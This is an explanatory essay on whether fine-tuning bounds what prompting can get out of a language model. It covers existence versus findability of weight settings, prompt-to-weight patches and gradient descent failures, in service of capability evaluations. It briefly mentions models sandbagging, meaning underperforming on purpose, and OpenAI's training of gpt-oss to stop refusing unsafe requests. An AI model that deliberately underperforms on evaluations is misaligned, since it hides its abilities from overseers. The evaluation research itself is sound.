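# Existence and Findability in the Argument That Searching Weights Beats Searching Prompts

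## What does the argument that weight search beats prompting claim?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training changes and that stay fixed while the model answers. They also depend on the text the model is given, including the prompt, which is the instructions, examples or reference material that someone places before a query. With the same weights, a model can do badly at a task under one prompt and well under another.

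Anyone who wants better answers from a model can look for a better prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training its weights a little further. According to a common argument in AI safety, searching over weights is at least as powerful as searching over prompts, so no prompt could get a higher score from the original model than the fine-tuned model gets. This argument conflates a claim about which weight settings exist with a claim about which of them training finds.

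### Loss, gradient descent and fine-tuning runs

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a measure of success that suits both searching weights and searching prompts. A task is a finite set of queries paired with their right answers. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The loss on the task is the average over its pairs. A prompt solves the task to a given level if this average is at or below that level when the same prompt precedes every query.

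Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights. For each weight it computes how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small way in the other direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A fine-tuning run takes a finite number of such steps from an existing model's weights, with a fixed dataset, learning rate and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps). When nobody can write out the right answers but somebody can grade attempts, reinforcement learning replaces the dataset with a reward. The model makes complete attempts at the task, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

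### Why an evaluator wants a limit

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a model could help an amateur break into a computer network. One successful prompt shows that it could, but a thousand failed prompts do little to show that it couldn't, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens each, and some user may find one that the evaluator missed. The evaluator therefore needs a score that no prompt will exceed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) defines a capability evaluation as one that yields such an upper bound, on the score that a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, is supposed to supply the bound.

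There is probably no efficient general method for finding the best prompt. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a task with a single query. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but no efficient method can find one in every case unless many other hard problems also have efficient methods. The proof uses models specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show how hard the search is for any particular model in use.

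Fine-tuning seems to avoid the difficulty. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger trusts evaluations more when they first train the model on the task than when they only prompt it, because training penalizes a model for holding back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists fine-tuning access as one advantage evaluators may have over malicious users, though evaluators lose that advantage once attackers have the weights.

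OpenAI faced that last situation in 2025, when it planned to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the upper limit of misuse by training the model to be as dangerous as they could. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it with a web browser on biology tasks and, separately, in a terminal on hacking competitions. On their in-house biology tests, the trained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one benchmark and trailed it on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. This estimate of the worst case relies heavily on the disputed inference that others will not get much more out of the model than OpenAI's best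 training run did.

### The premises and the two inequalities

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. For every prompt, some weight setting makes the model behave without the prompt as it did with it.
2. So the best weight setting scores at least as high on a task as the best prompt does with the original weights.
3. A fine-tuning run of realistic size reaches a weight setting at least as good as the best prompt.
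4. So no prompt will get more out of the original model than the run did.

Line 1 is the existence claim and line 3 is the findability claim. The short version of the argument, that weights are freer than prompts and so fine-tuning gives a ceiling, jumps from line 2 to line 4. As inequalities between scores on a task, the two claims are:

Existence: max over weights of score ≥ max over prompts of score

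Findability: score(run with given data, learning rate and steps) ≥ max over prompts of score

The findability inequality does not follow from the existence inequality. A run ends at one weight setting, so its score is at most the maximum over weights. If the existence claim is true, the best prompt's score is also at most that maximum, but the run can still score lower than the prompt. For example, if the best weights score 95 and the best prompt scores 80, a run that scores 60 is consistent with lines 1 and 2. In the extreme case, a run of zero steps returns the original model, so the findability inequality fails if any prompt improves that model's score. The existence inequality does follow from the findability inequality, because if a run matches the best prompt, the weight setting it ends at does too.

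The existence inequality is also easier to satisfy than it looks. It requires only that some weight setting score as high as the best prompt, and for a fixed test, a large enough network has a setting that has memorized the answers. Nobody would take that setting's perfect score as an estimate of what the original model can do. The maximum over weights is therefore usually far too high to serve as the evaluator's estimate, and the evaluator never observes it anyway, only the score of a run.

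Many results in the theory of prompting support line 1 by showing that weights can do what prompts cannot. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a model and a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can make the model fit, even if the prompt can consist of arbitrary vectors instead of words. Retraining one type of layer easily makes the model fit both examples. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows that no prompt can optimally adapt a predictor trained on coins of every bias to a mixture of only two coins. Changing the weights can do more because it also changes how the model updates on what it reads.

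These results are good evidence that weights can do things prompts can't, but they aren't evidence that weights can do everything prompts can, which line 1 requires. *Learning without training* (2025) addresses that requirement more directly. It describes a simplified linear setting in which reading examples in a prompt has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent.

Line 3 has had fewer explicit defenders. Joe Carlsmith stated something close to it in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), where sandbagging means underperforming on purpose. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can get the model to do it. One reader objected that this may be empty. Researchers often define "capable of the task" as "learns the task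 after a little fine-tuning", which makes the hypothesis true by definition. The objection is fair, so the hypothesis needs some evidence of ability that does not itself come from fine-tuning, such as a prompt that works.

### Three readings of "dominates"

When people call weight search dominant over prompt search, they may have any of three comparisons in mind. The best-case reading compares the best weights with the best prompt, and it is the existence inequality. The single-run reading compares one particular run with the best prompt, and it is the findability inequality. The equal-effort reading compares two searches, each with the same budget:

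best score found by fine-tuning with budget B ≥ best score found by prompting with budget B

The equal-effort reading comes from a comment by Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models. Chan was responding to Theodore Chapman's *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), which reports that the same model, fine-tuned on chess, played at different levels depending on how the prompt laid out the game. Chapman concluded that a fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of the best that many people trying many formats could reach. Chan agreed that nobody should treat a particular run as an upper bound, since a bad random seed can spoil one. But Chan still thought it plausible that trying very hard at fine-tuning elicits abilities more efficiently than trying very hard at prompting, and suspected that this is closer to what people mean when they call fine-tuning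 an upper bound.

That is probably what people mean, but it changes what they can conclude. The equal-effort reading is an empirical generalization about two search procedures, and neither the existence claim nor any single failed run can settle it. It yields a limit only if the people searching for prompts put in no more effort than the evaluator put into training. Redwood Research similarly argues that an assessment by a team standing in for attackers depends on whether the team has more labor and skill than those attackers. Wallace and colleagues reasoned this way when they modeled an adversary with strong technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. Matching users' effort is harder for a model with millions of them, because their combined attempts at prompting may exceed what any evaluator can put into training.

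### Jermyn's argument that fine-tuning can approximate any prompt

Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, has given an argument for existence that also shows where findability fails. He treats a language model as a probability distribution π(x) over whole texts x. Prompting conditions this distribution on certain tokens appearing at certain positions. Fine-tuning can also condition it, through a reward.

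The link is a theorem about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training of this kind maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the optimum is the original model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

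π′(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof with β written out. Substituting π′ into the objective gives a constant minus β × KL(new model ‖ π′), which is largest when the new model equals π′. The original model therefore acts as a prior and the reward as evidence.

Jermyn then picks a reward that mimics a prompt. The reward is λ times the number of prompt positions where the text has the prompt's token. Under the theorem, each mismatch divides a text's relative probability by exp(λ/β), which is about 22,000 when λ/β is 10. As λ grows without limit, the probability of texts with any mismatch goes to zero, leaving the original distribution conditioned on the prompt. Other rewards give other conditions, including many that no fixed tokens could express, such as never describing violence. The only restriction in principle is that a text with zero probability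 under the original model keeps zero probability.

The construction falls slightly short of line 1, which requires a model that answers as if it had read a prompt that appears nowhere in the text. When the prompt comes at the start of the text, the new model writes the chosen tokens itself and then continues as the old model would have after reading them, so the prompt still appears in the text.

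Jermyn himself gives the larger qualification, which is that all of this holds only if training converges to the optimum. Consider a reward for texts that begin with the factorization of some large composite number. Grading is easy because multiplying the factors is fast. But the model will almost never write the factors by chance, and the reward teaches it nothing until it does. If one rollout in a trillion succeeds, the run needs about a trillion rollouts to produce its first success, while someone who already knows the factors can type them into a prompt. Jermyn concludes that fine-tuning can impose any such condition in principle but not in practice, and that it suits properties that are easy to check and not too rare in what the model already writes. Training on easier targets can also depart from the theorem. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty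 often makes little difference compared with stopping a run early, and a run that stops early need not have reached the distribution in the proof.

### Three places where a run can fall short

The standard approach in learning theory is to divide such failures into three types of error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) defines approximation error as the loss from considering only a restricted class of functions, estimation error as the loss from fitting a finite sample instead of the whole distribution, and optimization error as the loss from solving the fitting problem only approximately. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou (2008) with introducing the optimization term, and Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organize their review of neural network theory, *Error Analysis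 of Deep Learning*, around the same division.

The division carries over to the comparison with prompts. Let each name below stand for a score on the task, and let "favored weights" be the setting that best fits the data or rewards that the run receives:

best prompt − run = (best prompt − best weights) + (best weights − favored weights) + (favored weights − run)

The first bracket concerns what the weights can represent. If the existence inequality is true, this bracket is zero or negative, which gives fine-tuning a head start. For LoRA, which learns only a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices, "best weights" means the best that such an addition can produce, so the head start may shrink. The second bracket concerns what the training signal conveys, and it is never negative. The third concerns what the optimizer reaches. Findability holds when the head start is at least as large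 as the other two brackets combined. If the best prompt scores 80, the best weights 95, the favored weights 85 and the run 70, the brackets are −15, 10 and 15. The run then scores 10 points below the best prompt, even though the best weights would score 15 points above it.

The signal can fail in less obvious ways than a shortage of data. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to imitate the humans could teach it to work worse, and more training would not help. The factorization example is also a signal failure, because a model gets no information from a reward it never receives. In reinforcement learning, though, signal failures are harder to separate from optimizer failures, because the rollouts a run learns from depend on its earlier training steps.

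A wider class of functions lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error, because more settings fit the same data equally well and only some of them do well on new queries. The freedom of weights that makes line 1 plausible may therefore make line 3 harder to satisfy. Prompts have less of this problem. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new queries grows roughly in line with the prompt's length. Fine-tuning may adjust billions of weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how much data a network needs, so experiments are needed to measure the size of fine-tuning's disadvantage.

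### Known and unknown prompts

How informative the signal is depends mainly on whether anyone has the prompt. If the prompt is known, the evaluator can run the model with it on as many queries as the budget allows and train the unprompted model to match the outputs, a method called context distillation. Those outputs are training examples of exactly the behavior in question. The evaluator can also skip the training and record the model's score with the prompt. A known prompt therefore poses no great problem for setting a limit, even when fine-tuning fails to reproduce its effect, because the evaluator reports whichever score is higher.

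If a prompt would work but nobody has written it, training has no teacher and has to reach the same behavior from whatever demonstrations or rewards the evaluator can supply. Jermyn's prompt-mimicking reward doesn't help, because it is given for particular tokens and someone has to know which ones. Yet these unknown prompts are the reason for wanting a limit. An experiment in which training copies a known prompt perfectly would show that the weights can represent the prompt's effect and that the optimizer can reach it, but not whether an ordinary training signal would have led there without the prompt.

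## Is there always a weight setting that does what a prompt does?

There is almost always a weight change that reproduces a prompt's effect at a single token, and it has a short formula. The results are weaker when one weight change has to work for a range of queries. In one simplified kind of model, prompts can be converted exactly into parameters, but in ordinary models the fixed weight changes that researchers have computed only approximate the prompt's effect.

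### A patch for one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers called blocks. Each block updates every token's vector in two stages. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a small neural network called an MLP processes each vector separately. A prompt placed before a query can therefore affect the query's token vectors only through attention.

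*Learning without training* uses this fact to turn a prompt into a weight change. Let a be the vector that attention produces at some token without the prompt, and let a + δ be the vector it produces with the prompt. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so with the prompt it computes W(a + δ). To get the same result without the prompt, the matrix needs a change ΔW such that

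(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), or more simply, ΔW a = Wδ

One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the right-hand side by a produces aᵀa, which equals ‖a‖² and cancels, leaving Wδ. The formula fails only if a is zero. Many other matrices solve the equation, but this one, called the token patch, has the smallest sum of squared entries and leaves W's effect on every vector at right angles to a unchanged.

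Transformers also have residual connections, which carry the attention output around the MLP and add it to the MLP's output. Changing W does not affect this path, so a second patch adds δ to the MLP's final bias, a vector of constants. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched model without the prompt and the original model with it had outputs that differed by about 10⁻⁶.

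The derivation works for any δ, whether or not it comes from a prompt, so it reveals less about prompts than it may seem to. A matrix with a thousand rows and columns has a million entries to adjust, and one token imposes only a thousand conditions on them, so for any target vector there is a patch that produces it. Computing the patch also requires δ, which comes from running the model with the prompt.

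The same paper shows that as the prompt's tokens arrive one by one, the successive patches take the form of gradient descent steps. This gives little support to the findability claim because, as the paper notes, any sequence of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient steps on suitably chosen losses. An experiment on linear regression provides stronger evidence, though only for one small model and one kind of task. In it, fine-tuning on the prompt's examples lowered the test error much as the patches did and moved the weights in similar directions.

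### Patching a modern model

The derivation above fits a textbook transformer better than it fits the models people use. Gemma and Llama, for instance, have no final bias that could absorb the residual change. Their MLPs are also gated, which means that they multiply the input by two matrices and use one product to scale the other. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the patch to these designs. In a Gemma block, both input matrices get a patch of the same form as before. The residual change goes into a vector of trainable scales that multiplies the MLP's output entry by entry:

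change in scales = δ ÷ (MLP output before scaling), entry by entry

For a model with many layers, their algorithm works from the bottom up:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and the query, and record what each layer outputs at the current token.
2. Run the model without the prompt, and compute the patch that makes the first layer's output equal the recorded one.
3. Feed the patched layer's actual output into the next layer, patch that one in the same way, and continue to the top.

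Because each layer starts from what the patched layer below really produced, each patch also corrects the rounding errors of the earlier ones.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested the algorithm on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, with prompts such as a request for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model without the prompt chose the same token as the prompted model every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because dividing by entries close to zero magnifies rounding errors. A more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. With Falcon-7B, whose design avoids that division, the patched and prompted models matched in both formats.

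The match was close partly because the patch was new for every token. At each step, Goldwaser and colleagues computed fresh weights that absorbed the prompt and everything the model had written so far. A fifty-token answer therefore uses fifty weight settings, and finding each one requires first running the model with the prompt. The existence claim requires one weight setting that works throughout. Goldwaser and colleagues say their patches don't immediately provide one, and that naively applying one token's patches while the model writes freely fails because the newly written tokens add their own attention values. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also derived a different patch for each position in the text.

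Even the one-token result depends on the architecture. If a block normalizes its MLP's output to a standard size and has no trainable scales, the MLP's contribution has a maximum length, so no setting of the MLP's weights can produce δ if δ is large enough. Goldwaser and colleagues proved this, though they say no real model has such a block.

### Why one patch may not serve two queries

A small example shows what goes wrong when one patch has to work for several queries. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the correct result for any query is a + δ.

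For the first query, a = (1,0) and δ = (0,1). The token patch is [[0,0],[1,0]], which adds a vector's first coordinate to its second. The patched matrix turns (1,0) into (1,1), as it should.

For the second query, a = (1,1) and δ = (0,0), so the prompt makes no difference and the correct result is (1,1). The first query's patch gives (1,2) instead.

A different change, [[0,0],[1,−1]], works for both queries. It increases the second coordinate by the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 for the first query and 0 for the second. But suppose a third query has a = (2,1). Since (2,1) is the sum of (1,0) and (1,1), and a matrix acts on a sum by acting on each part, any change that works for the first two queries must add (0,1) to the third. The result is wrong unless the third query's δ is (0,1).

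The same holds in higher dimensions. With vectors of a thousand coordinates, one change to W can exactly match the prompt's effect on up to a thousand linearly independent queries. With more queries, it can match the effect on all of them only if Wδ is a linear function of a.

In a real transformer it generally isn't. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens to one attention head (a unit that does one such mixing of tokens) when a single extra vector precedes the text. The head's output changes from a to

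(1 − α)a + αv

where v is a fixed vector that comes from the prefix and α is the share of attention that the token pays to it. So δ = α(v − a). If α were the same for every query, one fixed change would reproduce the prefix exactly: multiply W by 1 − α and add αWv to the bias that follows it. But α depends on the query, because attention works by comparing the current token with each earlier one.

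How much this matters depends on how much α varies. Petrov and colleagues trained longer prefixes and found that the attention on each prefix position stayed nearly constant across inputs, which is the favorable case for a fixed patch. Written prompts may well be less favorable. A reference document, for example, is useful because different questions lead the model to attend to different passages.

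### Fitting a static patch

If no single change is exact, the natural fallback is the one with the smallest total error. *Learning without training* takes a set of calibration queries, with vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, and picks the matrix M that minimizes

Σ ‖M aₖ − W δₖ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is a static patch. Suppose the third query in the example has δ = (0,0). The best-fitting patch for the three queries is then [[0,0],[2/3,−1]], which misses each of them by 1/3 in the second coordinate, though the patch for the first two queries got both exactly right.

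The paper tests this on a single transformer block trained on linear regression, using 1 to 100 calibration queries to fit the patch and 100 new queries to evaluate it. With few calibration queries, the patch fitted those but did badly on the new ones. As the number of calibration queries grew, the errors on the two sets moved closer together and the patched output approached the prompted model's.

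Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, scaled the method to the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They ran the model on example texts with the instruction and recorded the attention outputs. Then they ran it without the instruction and fitted a patch to the differences at each layer. They tested the patched model on new inputs, except with made-up dictionaries, where they tested its recall of the entries.

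| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall from a made-up dictionary of 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Recall from a made-up dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

(The translation scores measure similarity of meaning; the others count correct answers.)

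Static patches can lose some of the effect of an instruction, as well as new information. In the capitals task, the prompt was a short instruction and the model already had the capitals in its weights, yet accuracy fell by 31 points. On another task, rewriting toxic sentences politely, the patched model removed as much toxicity as the prompted one but preserved the original meaning less well, with a similarity score of 62 against 68.

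The dictionary patches also worked less well when Mazzawi and colleagues worded the questions differently from those used to fit the patch. Accuracy on the 32-entry dictionary fell from 91% to 42.7%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but they gave no score for the prompted model on the reworded questions, so some of it may have come from the questions being harder.

These numbers measure the errors of one fitting procedure, not how well the best weights could do. The capitals patch, for example, used five demonstrations and no penalty on large changes. A better fit might close much of the gap. At least one fixed weight setting reaches 47.6% without the prompt, and others might do better.

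### When one fixed change is exact

In one family of models, the conversion is exact for every query. Attention computes a vector q for the current token, and a vector k and a vector v for each earlier token. It compares q with each k to get a weight, and averages the v vectors using those weights. A standard transformer bases the weight on the exponential of q·k. Linearized attention, a cheaper variant, uses φ(q)·φ(k) for some function φ. The weighted sum is then

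φ(q)ᵀ × Σ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ

The current token's query appears only outside the sum, so the prompt's tokens add the same matrix to the sum whatever that query is. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) stores that matrix in the model as a new bias, adjusted for position, and adds a second bias for the term that normalizes the attention weights. On a synthetic task that requires carrying over letter pairings from the prompt, a 12-layer model scored 99.95% with the prompt, 2.23% without it and 99.95% after conversion.

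For standard attention, Chen and colleagues could only approximate the conversion. On GPT-2, removing the prompt changed the model's logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities) by 16.56%. With the added biases in place of the prompt, the difference was 9.17%, so the conversion recovered a little under half of the prompt's effect by this measure.

The exact conversion adds new parameters to the model. Chen and colleagues showed why changing the existing weights of a linear attention layer can't always reproduce the prompt's effect. If the query's vectors are all zero, they contribute nothing to the sum under any weights, but the prompt usually does contribute something. *Learning without training* credits them with proving exact conversion impossible in standard architectures, but their argument covers only the existing weights of one linear attention layer. It doesn't settle whether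 the MLPs or other layers could compensate.

Adding parameters makes it easy to match a prompt exactly in standard transformers too. Prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors at the start of the text in every layer. Petrov and colleagues point out that any prompt has an equivalent prefix, made of the vectors that the model would compute at the prompt's positions. If those stored vectors count as weights, the existence claim is exactly true for every query. But it is then trivial, because the prompt is still there in another form, so the claim is only interesting for the weights that the model already has.

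### What the existence claim has to hold fixed

*Learning without training* says its results suggest that in general "the context cannot be exactly represented by a single, fixed weight update", but it doesn't prove this. Its reason is that the formula for the patch depends on the token. That alone can't prove the claim, because one matrix can work for queries whose token patches differ, as it does for the first two queries in the worked example. A proof would have to rule out every other weight setting, including those that change all the layers at once and reach the right answer through different intermediate vectors.

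Whether or not exactness is possible, the claim in line 1 of the argument is too loose to assess until someone specifies what "behave as it did" covers. A more careful version is:

For a given prompt, range of texts and tolerance, some setting of the model's existing weights reproduces the prompt's effect without the prompt. With that setting, the model's next-token probabilities are within the tolerance of the prompted model's at every token of every text in the range.

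If the range is a single token, the token patch proves that the claim holds with no error, under the conditions above. The claim is harder to satisfy over a wider range, and the reworded dictionary questions suggest that a patch can fail just outside the range it was fitted to.

The tolerance matters more for long answers than for short ones. Suppose a patched model picks the same token as the prompted model 99% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that the two agree throughout a 200-token answer is then about 13%. Many of the differences will be harmless changes of wording, but a single wrong token can break a long program.

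A prompt also adds computation, because a transformer does a fixed amount of work at each position in each layer. Some of this extra work is easy to replace. In a model that reads from left to right, the vectors at the prompt's positions don't depend on the query that follows, so they could in principle be stored. Looking up information in the prompt is harder to replace because it does depend on the query. With a 10,000-token document in the prompt, each attention head can compare each token of the query with 10,000 positions in every layer. Without the document, the same weights that handle everything else have to do this work too.

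The weights probably have enough room to store the information in a prompt. Ten thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 166,000 bits, while a billion 16-bit weights hold 16 billion bits. But a model of fixed depth and width may not be able to retrieve the right part of that information for every query. An unprompted model also lacks the extra token positions that a prompt provides for computation. It regains some of them if it can write out its reasoning before it answers, so a fair comparison should state how many tokens the prompted and unprompted models can each use.

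An evaluator does not need much of this precision, because line 2 of the argument concerns only scores. Weights that reproduce the prompt's effect imperfectly are therefore not a counterexample to the existence inequality, particularly since other weight changes may raise the score by more than the imperfection lowers it. The inequality is most doubtful when the score depends on retrieving details from a long prompt and the test is too large or too varied for the weights to memorize the answers.

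### Are weights more expressive than prompts?

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefix-tuning, and therefore prompting, is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. They argue from the formula above, in which a prefix takes a share α of a token's attention and scales down the attention on everything else by the same factor, 1 − α. A prefix therefore can't change which of two query words a head attends to more within the same layer, but retraining the attention weights can.

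They demonstrated this on a one-layer transformer trained to sort digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning with one vector scored 0%. Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. In a model trained on four tasks with no indication of which one to do, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a 40-layer version could also combine two of its tasks with 93% accuracy, but it scored 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill.

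*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* uses probability theory to draw a similar distinction. It treats a well-trained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of possible tasks and narrows it as it reads. A long enough sequence of ordinary tokens can make the predictor nearly optimal for a task from training, but a prompt can't select behavior unlike anything in training.

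But "strictly less expressive" also requires that weights can do everything prompts can, which is false for a single attention layer. Suppose the query is one token. Without a prefix, the token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output is a linear function of its input whatever its weights are. With a prefix, α varies with the input, so the output is no longer linear. For example, if the vectors are single numbers, the query, key and value weights all equal 1, and the prefix is 1, then the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0.5, 1 and about 1.88, which don't lie on a straight line. In a full model, the MLP after the attention layer can make up for some or all of this, but proving that takes a separate argument from the result about attention order.

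Other theorems seem to show that prompts can be as powerful as weights. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that a suitable transformer with frozen weights and a single attention head can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, given the right prefix. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes an eight-layer transformer, with a special function in its first layer, that needs only short prompts to approximate continuous functions. Petrov and colleagues themselves built a transformer in which one freely chosen vector can select any mapping from an input token to an output token.

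These transformers have weights that their designers chose for the purpose, so the theorems don't apply to just any model an evaluator might have. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, raise this objection to earlier work and note that nothing guarantees that training would find such weights. They then show that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones, given a suitable prompt of real-valued vectors.

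Their construction is simple. To imitate a function f, take n sample points xᵢ with known values yᵢ, and choose prompt vectors so that attention computes

Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

This is a weighted average of the known values. The samples nearest to the new input x count most, and h sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. Each prompt vector stores one sample, and the random network does the averaging. For the smoothest functions in the class, with inputs that vary in d dimensions, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many prompt vectors when d is 1, and 64 times as many when d is 10.

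This doesn't contradict the limits that Petrov and colleagues found. In Hsu and Lai's setting the query is a single token, so there is no order of attention within the query for a prefix to reverse. They also use soft prompts, which are made of arbitrary vectors that can't be typed as text. Text prompts are far more restricted. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to map each input token to an output token, and a one-token text prompt can select at most ten of them.

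The soft prompt also contains sampled values of f, so anyone who can write it already knows the function well. Theorems about weights have a similar weakness, since they don't give the number of examples or training steps needed to reach a good setting. So existence theorems alone, in either direction, can't settle which search will do better with a given budget.

The sorting experiment illustrates the difference between a weight setting existing and training finding it. Fine-tuning reached 85% on descending order, but weights that score about 91% must exist, because swapping the model's representations of 0 and 7, 1 and 6, and so on, at both input and output, turns the original ascending sorter into an equally accurate descending one. The gap may be chance, since results varied by 5 points either way across random seeds. Still, the better setting can be described in one line, and on average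 the training runs did not reach it.

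## Can gradient descent miss a weight setting that exists?

Gradient descent can miss a weight setting that exists because it uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. It can settle at a poor setting, or make no progress, while a much better one exists elsewhere. Researchers have found simple tasks on which this happens almost every time. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model seems much less likely to fail this way, but most of the evidence for that comes from skills that pretraining had already made easy to learn.

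### Local minima, saddle points and plateaus

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any point where its slope is zero is a lowest point. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses. Take a model with a single weight w and the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w

The loss has slope 4w³ − 4w + 0.3. At w = 1.1 the slope is about 1.22, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the first three steps move w to about 1.04, 1.01 and 0.99. The run settles near w = 0.96, where the slope is zero and the loss is about 0.29. This point is a local minimum, lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall. The best setting is near w = −1.04, where the loss is about −0.31. A hill separates the two, peaking near w = 0.08 with a loss of about 1.01, and the run can't cross it by taking small downhill steps. The same run would have found the best setting if it had started just to the left of the peak.

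LoRA is a simple example of another kind of obstacle. Suppose the loss for one weight is (w − 1)², an ordinary bowl. LoRA learns its weight change as a product of two matrices, so with one weight it sets w = ab and trains a and b on the loss (ab − 1)². When a and b are both zero, the slope is zero for each. But the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so this is a saddle point, not a minimum. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) shows that LoRA has zero slope when both matrices are zero, whatever the original loss looks like. In practice, LoRA avoids starting exactly at this point by setting one matrix to zero and the other to random numbers.

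Saddle points can slow a run down, but they rarely trap it. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) relies on a 2016 proof that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle point with a downward-curving direction. Plateaus can be worse, because the slope is close to zero in every direction over a wide region. The steps there are tiny, and if the run estimates the slope from a sample of the data, their direction is mostly random.

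Local minima are probably less of a danger in large models than the one-weight example suggests. With a billion weights, a point is a local minimum only if no small movement in any direction lowers the loss. If a hill blocks one direction, there may be a way around it in another.

### Finding the best weights is hard in the worst case

Training can be intractable even for a network with three nodes. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network correctly label every input in a given list of positive and negative examples. The search for the best prompt is also NP-complete.

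The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a training set. Given a set of items and a list of combinations of them, the puzzle asks whether the items can be split into two groups so that neither group contains a whole combination. Each item becomes an input with a single 1, labeled negative. Each listed combination becomes an input with 1s for all its items, labeled positive, and the input of all zeros is also labeled positive. To fit these labels, each hidden node has to separate some of the items from the all-zeros input, and the items it separates form one group. A node that separated every item in a listed combination would also separate the input for that combination, which has to stay on the positive side. With six extra examples to rule out other arrangements, weights that fit all the labels exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

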